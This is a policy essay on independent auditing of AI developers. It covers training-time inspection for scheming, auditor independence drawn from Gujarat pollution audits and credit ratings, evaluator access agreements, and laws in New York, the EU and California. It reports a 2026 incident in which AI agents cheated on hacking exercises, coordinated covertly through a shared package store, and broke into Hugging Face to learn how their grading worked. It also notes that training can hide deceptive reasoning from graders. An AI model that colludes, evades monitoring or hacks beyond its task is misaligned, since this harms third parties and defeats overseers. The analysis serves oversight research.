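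Developers could remove the evidence without meaning to. Suppose staff notice during training that a model's written reasoning includes plans to trick its graders. They add examples of better reasoning, and the plans disappear. A few weeks later they find a similar problem and fix it the same way. Each repair is sensible, but after enough of them the staff may have selected a model whose reasoning merely looks good. A test of the finished model would find nothing wrong whether the repairs had cured the problem or hidden it.

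Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training itself, in three ways:

1. They test several versions of the model from different stages of training. The developer can run the tests and send back the results, but outsiders learn more if they can query each version themselves and follow up on anything odd.
2. They inspect the training data and the tasks on which the model practised, including what it did in them and how the developer scored it. This can reveal whether training repeatedly rewarded deception, and whether the cause was one faulty data set or something more general.
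3. They review the developer's decisions. For each change of course, the developer records what staff noticed and what they did about it.

The second is the most sensitive. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with the short stretch of training between two versions that behave very differently. An auditor could also write instructions for an AI to search the data, let the developer run the search, and see only the scores or a few of the most suspicious examples.

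These inspections need not delay a release, because auditors could do much of the work during training. But the inspections would take up the company's staff time, and a serious finding might still delay the release.

The case for assessing models during training remains uncertain. Apollo Research is very unsure whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards, and a model might never reveal it. Nobody yet knows how to test for it reliably, even with perfect access, or how many repairs of the kind described above are too many. Apollo Research also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. Developers won't want to open their training to people without experience of this work, and outsiders can't gain that experience without access. This is a good reason to begin with small trials on old models.

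Reviewing decisions looks like the easiest place to start, because a log of repairs reveals much less than the training data. The developer writes the log, though, and could leave out an embarrassing repair. An auditor who also had two or three earlier versions of the model could look for sudden changes in its behaviour and ask the developer about any that weren't in the log.

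## Whether auditors can be independent of those they audit

An auditor who finds a repair missing from the developer's log still has to be willing to report it. That is harder if the developer chose the auditor, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since the 1990s, the state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions for the state regulator. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories and kept it for the rest.

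Each factory in the treatment group got a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could not reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors repeatedly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the figure from the repeat measurements was 59 per cent. The cluster of readings just below the limit looks more like auditors giving customers the result they wanted than like faulty instruments, which would have made some readings too high and others too low.

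Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from better firms being in the treatment group. The factories also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations.

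Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Random assignment might achieve little if nobody repeats the measurements, since a lazy auditor could still invent the numbers. Repeating them might not help much either if a factory can replace an auditor who tells the truth. Emissions are also unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney, whereas there is no check that simple for a claim that an AI model won't deceive its users.

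### Shopping for a rating

Banks that bundled mortgages into bonds before the 2008 crash needed a credit rating to sell them, and they paid the agency that provided it. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crash. Conflicts of interest don't explain all of these downgrades. The agencies also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and an agency with no conflict could have made the same mistake.

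Shopping for a rating can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency wrongly gives a bad bond the top rating one time in five, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that can ask three agencies and publish only the best answer has a 49 per cent chance of getting the top rating for a bad bond. If someone else assigns the bank a single agency, the chance is 20 per cent.

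In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to new bonds of this kind. The final law only required the financial regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never set up such a system. Credit ratings therefore have no equivalent of Gujarat's experiment, and issuers still mostly choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

AI companies can also shop for auditors, by choosing which evaluators to invite and what to ask them. Unlike Gujarat's factories, which had to submit an audit, they can usually keep evaluators out altogether.

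### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. But an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

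About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI had not switched on the transcript check.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that a team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, and that early signals could have led to a faster response. An investigation could therefore embarrass OpenAI, which makes it a good test of how independent an invited investigator can be.

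### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety. It first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

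In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra says the team's view of the attack changed substantially during the visits, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to its original offer and not allowed the extra days, the public would have had a much poorer account and no easy way to know it.

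The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise had encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which is reasonable but also the most likely to shift some of the blame onto the exercise.

According to Redwood Research, the agreement did not let the investigators examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced such behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry, and anything after 13 July, including an episode in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks that episode probably reveals more about how serious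 the problem was and whether OpenAI has fixed it.

The investigators also couldn't send requests to the main model, an unreleased one that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the exercise with different instructions to see whether the model still attacked. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had asked for this kind of access in future investigations, along with the right to analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

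OpenAI's choice of data could have misled the investigators. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. Before the third visit OpenAI searched more broadly, for any agent that had used the main message board, and found 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

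This was a good test because it would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, whether deliberate or accidental. It still relied on OpenAI for the copy of the message board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages before OpenAI made the copy, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report to the company, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They state at the start of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. That statement is very useful because readers could not otherwise tell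 how heavily the report had been edited.

Readers therefore have good reason to trust most of what Wijk and colleagues found on the seven questions, but they can't infer anything from the report's omission of training, safeguards and the later break-in.

### Dependence without a fee

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, and in that respect it was more independent than Gujarat's auditors or the rating agencies. But OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the investigators' main tool, roughly $400,000 worth of free AI use to read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk found it "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

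METR depends on AI companies for access, which is harder to replace than a fee. An auditor who loses a client can find another, but an evaluator of frontier AI has only a handful of companies to study. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that an evaluator who refuses fees is still under pressure to stay on good terms with the companies it studies.

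METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that angered two or three of these companies would lose access to many of the models it evaluates.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, one AI company said it had sometimes paid private consultants for evaluations, but that payment did not depend on what they found. That rules out paying directly for a favourable result, but it doesn't solve the problem in Gujarat, where a factory that disliked an auditor's findings could hire someone else the next year. A better survey question would have been how often a company rehired evaluators who had criticised it.

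Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, but they may still need those companies' cooperation. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had not been able to test properly whether the final version's safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public could rely only on OpenAI's assurance that they did.

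### What the September promises became

Companies were giving evaluators even less freedom shortly before the attack. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In September, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, mainly so that rival companies could trust each other to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

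UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed an agreement with the White House to have independent evaluations. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says it committed to allow independent assessments of its safety controls. This commitment requires much less than Altman promised, since someone can assess a safety control without an employee's access to the rest of the company. Zvi thinks OpenAI may well have kept to the accord.

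Negotiations over the details were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic then became more open. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table below compares the Hugging Face investigation with the most detailed of the later arrangements.

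| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months |
| Scope | Seven questions about one attack | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
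| Contact with staff | Interviews on request, nine of them in some depth | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; others only once OpenAI knows |
| What the company may keep back | The main model, and anything outside the seven questions | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything it withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
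| Redactions | Any non-public information except the general terms | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may disclose about redactions | Whether important information is missing | Whether they think each redaction was justified | How redactions affect the conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the three. Anthropic can't veto a report, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. But the terms exclude model architecture, which partly determines how much of a model's reasoning people can read, so a change that made the model harder to monitor might fall within the exclusion. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to the risks.

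Anthropic gives other evaluators much less access than it gives METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level get more information than those at the bottom and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the bottom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish its findings. Anthropic's conditions for evaluating frontier models include freedom to publish and financial and operational independence, so by its own standard a review at the lowest level isn't fully independent.

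OpenAI's four agreements also differ a good deal. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR and OpenAI also plan a review of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. It can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

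Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, hardly counts as an auditor. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to debug and improve their models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Zvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but any evaluator that a company might want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if no money has changed hands.

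### Talking to the staff

The biggest practical difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements may be who can talk to the evaluators. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence.

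Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff skipped a safety test before using a new model internally. If the records show this, Apollo can publish it. If there are no records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a rule like this. An engineer may be mistaken, and staff might talk less freely if an evaluator could publish every careless remark. But Apollo could handle that risk as a newspaper would, by looking for a second source and publishing OpenAI's denial. The rule about telling OpenAI first is harder to defend, because the employees with the most to reveal may be the ones who least want their managers to know they are talking.

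In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points to another gap. None of the four organisations can read the Slack messages that OpenAI employees send each other. Von Arx also thinks only two of the four can really talk to staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

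The story also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. This doesn't show why OpenAI fired any of the three. Even if the firings had nothing to do with evaluators, they could discourage staff from speaking to them, especially if OpenAI has to hear about the conversation first.

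An evaluator inside a company needs a way for staff to speak in confidence. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. These interviews would work best if everybody on the relevant teams had a short one, because managers then couldn't identify a critic from the list of people who had met the evaluators.

### Reasons for the restrictions

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry evaluators could carry information to rivals. The worry is plausible because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic presents evaluators' deep access as a substitute for publishing everything, with the evaluators sharing their reasoned conclusions and some of the evidence.

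OpenAI may also have a less admirable reason for caution. California is suing it, and the state's attorney general has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anything an evaluator publishes could help California in court. A company being sued may honestly believe that it removes only trade secrets, but define trade secrets broadly.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at AI Now and formerly at OpenAI, doubts that secrecy justifies such tight limits. Outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. The comparison is fair as far as confidentiality goes, but a small non-profit lacks the legal powers of nuclear and aviation regulators and their long experience of handling secrets.

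Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also argues, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six evaluators are too few to audit a frontier AI company. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with an employee's access. A year without reported problems therefore wouldn't prove that nothing went wrong, but six people can still find serious problems in the areas they have time to examine.

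Outside review under restrictive terms has already led to changes. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI reported fixing those that affected its live safeguards. Neither group had verified the fixes when the two announced their findings in October.

### Borrowing from Gujarat

Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder to transfer to AI than some of Gujarat's other remedies. Gujarat had enough pollution auditors to do this, but only a few organisations can evaluate frontier AI, and they specialise, as Apollo does in deception and SecureBio in biological threats. There might be only one qualified candidate for a given type of evaluation.

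Even a lottery among a few organisations would help a little. If four organisations could do a job and one was lenient, a company free to choose would always get the lenient one, while a lottery would assign it that one a quarter of the time. But evaluators would move between rivals more often, which would increase the risk of leaked secrets. Each organisation could reduce that risk by keeping separate teams for separate companies, but one with only a few dozen staff couldn't do this for many companies.

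It would be easier to have evaluators choose at random which employees to interview and which transcripts to read. OpenAI instead approves which employees some of its assessors can meet, and it used its own search to pick the first Hugging Face transcripts. Suppose 10 of the 200 people on a company's technical teams know about a skipped safety test. An evaluator who interviews 30 people at random has about an 81 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company chooses the 30, that chance could be zero. Random selection needs no additional auditors, and the company can't predict which records it would have to tidy up.

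It should also be feasible to pay for evaluators' salaries and computing power from a central fund supported by all the frontier companies. If five companies each had four investigations a year that used as much computing as the one into the Hugging Face attack, the computing would cost about $8 million a year. Evaluators could then use a rival's model, or one they ran themselves, to read a company's transcripts. The company would have to allow that model onto its premises, since OpenAI let the investigators study the logs only in its offices.

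A central fund would do less for METR, which already refuses fees, than for organisations that accept them. Rules on evaluators' independence, which California has begun to write into law, have the same limitation if they deal only with money. Even if the rules forbid a company to pay its evaluator, the evaluator still depends on the company if it needs the company's goodwill to get access.

Repeat checks may be the most useful practice to copy, though they also need skilled people. A second team could recheck a small random sample of the first team's work, such as its classification of 200 transcripts, for a fraction of the cost of a full audit. This would show whether the first team was careful, but it wouldn't confirm a broad judgment, such as that a model has no hidden goals.

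The second team should not be too close to the first. METR and Redwood are among the groups best able to check each other's work, but in 2026 they jointly investigated the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's monitoring. Cooperation made sense when so few people could do the job. For repeat checks, a government institute or a university group would be a better choice, perhaps with training from the evaluators. Some common standards for such work exist, including AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. METR (2025) mentions this standard, and METR staff contributed to it.

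Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a factory, while most AI evaluators report to the company and, after redactions, to the public. A regulator could receive the unredacted report in confidence, so the company could still keep its secrets from competitors. In the Hugging Face case, a regulator would have seen all of the more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning and could have judged whether OpenAI had a good reason to publish only 30.

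All these remedies depend on the company being unable to refuse, like Gujarat's factories. OpenAI can currently end the arrangement and wait for better terms if it dislikes the evaluator or the employees chosen by lottery.

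## What audits required by law have delivered

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. The law has worked badly, mostly because of how it decides who must be audited, who checks compliance, and what happens after a bad result. The European Union and California have handled these questions differently.

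### A ratio to publish but not to reach

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants that the software selects, divided by the highest share for any group. If the software selects 50 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 30/50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

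Employers have to publish the ratio, but it doesn't have to reach 0.8 or any other figure. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result, though they still have to obey the laws against discrimination. The theory was that job seekers would avoid employers with biased software, and employers would then look for fairer products.

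A ban on ratios below 0.8 would have been too crude. Suppose the software selects each applicant with a 10 per cent probability, and 100 people from each of two groups apply. The less selected group's ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance more than half the time. But a low ratio is a good reason to collect more data or explain the gap, and the law could have required employers to do that.

### Why silence proves nothing

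In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These low numbers do not necessarily show widespread disobedience.

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether any of these conditions applies. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and an interview 60 per cent needs no audit, but would need one if it reversed the weights.

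An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be breaking the law, but it may also not use such software, or have decided that the law doesn't apply. It could still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate the compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply, so the law had at least some effect.

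Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit quiet. A low ratio on a public website could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the fine for not posting, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. It is more likely that employers mainly published the good results than that most hiring software is fair.

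The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the output. The declarations would help show why some employers publish no audit, since an employer that wanted to avoid one would have to make a statement that an investigator could disprove if it were false.

### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all 116 audits that could be found from the law's first 16 months. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted here.

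Many of the ratios were weak evidence of how the software treated real applicants. About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data instead of actual hiring records, and some of these used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually give every group a similar result, however the software treats people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a firm may post an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants.

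Another problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked some of this information. Suppose the software selects 50 per cent of men and 45 of the 100 women who stated their sex, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women whom the software rejected, the true rate for women was 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio was 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that, in this worst case, the missing applicants could bring 70 per cent of the audits' ratios below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28 per cent.

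The measure itself can hide a large gap, even from an auditor who follows the rules exactly. For software that gives scores, a group's rate is the share of its members who score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women have a quarter of men's chance of an interview.

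Some vendors still made sweeping claims. One wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Critics of audits fear this kind of false assurance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. An audit of random numbers is an extreme example, but better rules about data would have prevented it.

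### An enforcer that waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. The city agency had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

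A better hotline would help only a little, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them and can't tell how much weight the employer gave it. The agency's own review couldn't make up for this. All 32 companies it covered had already published audits, so it could not catch an employer that ignored the law completely.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, and promised to review audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to study why so few people complained. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Employers that have posted a poor audit may well face it, but the agency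 is still unlikely to find those that have posted nothing unless someone complains.

### Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves much less doubt about who needs an audit than New York's law, under which an employer can avoid one by deciding privately that the law doesn't apply to it. The European Commission publishes a list of the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The company behind each one must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both sued to get off the list, and the EU's General Court ruled against them in 2025.

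The auditor checks each of the platform's duties and reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must then publish the audit and its response. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators receive everything.

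The first reports came out in late 2024, and auditors found failures at many of the platforms. The overall opinions are not very informative, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that got one minor procedure wrong can receive the same opinion as one that neglects dangerous content. The individual conclusions are more informative, especially on specific duties such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or to children. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote the assessment, but the Act gives no figure for how much risk is too much.

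The Act gives researchers access to platforms' data, in addition to requiring audits that the platforms pay for. Researchers who study systemic risks can ask for data that is already public on a platform, in a form they can analyse. Since October 2025 they can also apply for internal data, if a national regulator confirms that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

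In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It found that X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. On the same day, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok about its advertising archive instead of fining it. In October it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made public data too hard for researchers to get.

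The audits did not lead to the fine, because the Commission's own investigators had found the problems first. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before any of the audits came out. The audits may still have led platforms to fix faults that never became a case, but it is hard to tell how many they would have fixed anyway.

The Commission still took two years to reach a decision, although anyone could see the blue ticks and test the archive. A less visible violation could take longer. The Commission can at least impose a fine large enough to matter, up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

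### California's rules for auditors

California has begun by regulating auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires a company to have an audit.

AB 1405 applies to auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to Mondaq, they must register with the state from January 2029. They can't review their own earlier work, or accept an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. Anyone who was responsible for the matter at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Each report must describe the audit's results and limitations, and the auditor must keep the records for at least ten years.

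SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who prove their expertise. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit by one of these organisations is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This gives a careful company some reason to hire one, but a company that expects a bad report has less, because the report might help the person suing. The audits could therefore come mostly from companies that expected to do well, as they probably did in New York.

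California does require independent audits in one narrower field. A day after signing the two laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. For frontier AI, the state still relies mainly on SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

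On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some deadlines in the two audit laws by about a year, and asked a group of experts whether California should go further. The report that followed in November recommends that the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

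Under the report's proposals, the state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or lacked the technical skill, as CalMatters explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which was part of the successful experiment in Gujarat. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.

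These are only recommendations, and a new governor will have to act on them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Both would be useful, but without mandatory testing the state might learn that a model is dangerous only after an incident.

### Audits that can stop a product

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside audits of the largest AI companies, whereas the White House Accord depends on the companies keeping their word. An independent organisation would have to find that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are sponsoring the bill. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of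 AI models*. Another member of Congress, Ted Lieu, called for a committee vote in September, but the bill has not become law.

An audit of protocols could repeat the mistake Power described, in which the auditor confirms that good procedures exist but not that they work. The auditor would also need to test models. If each auditor decides what level of risk is acceptable, developers can look for a lenient one.

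The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is used to hire people, score borrowers, mark exams or decide who gets welfare benefits. But it lets the companies that make these systems confirm for themselves that they meet the rules. New York's law, despite its faults, does require someone from outside to check hiring software.

The AI Act mainly requires an outside assessor for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. But makers of these biometric systems can do the assessment themselves if they fully follow official technical standards. Many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready.

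The Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. A voluntary code of practice asks them to hire one, with exceptions, such as when they can't find anyone qualified. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which prevents the company from choosing its own examiner.

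Where the AI Act does require an outside assessor, a bad result has a much greater effect than in New York, because the company can't sell the product in the EU until the assessor, known as a notified body, issues a certificate. This gives the company a strong reason to fix what the assessor finds, but also to hide problems or pick a lenient assessor, since it can usually choose among several.

An audit required by law can fail if the company knows when inspectors are coming. For years the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP knew the inspection dates and hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits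 to device makers and test samples of their products. An AI auditor with the power to block a release would need something similar, such as the right to test the model customers are using without telling the company in advance.

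## Whether affected people can make a challenge succeed

An inspection might show that a company's hiring software rejects too many women, but it doesn't get any of those women an interview. To get a decision changed, the person affected usually has to challenge it. European law now gives people several ways to do that, and online platforms alone reverse millions of decisions a year. Yet in some of the worst failures of official computer systems, people had a right of appeal from the start, and some won their appeals, but the system kept making the same mistake about others.

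### The right to contest an automated decision

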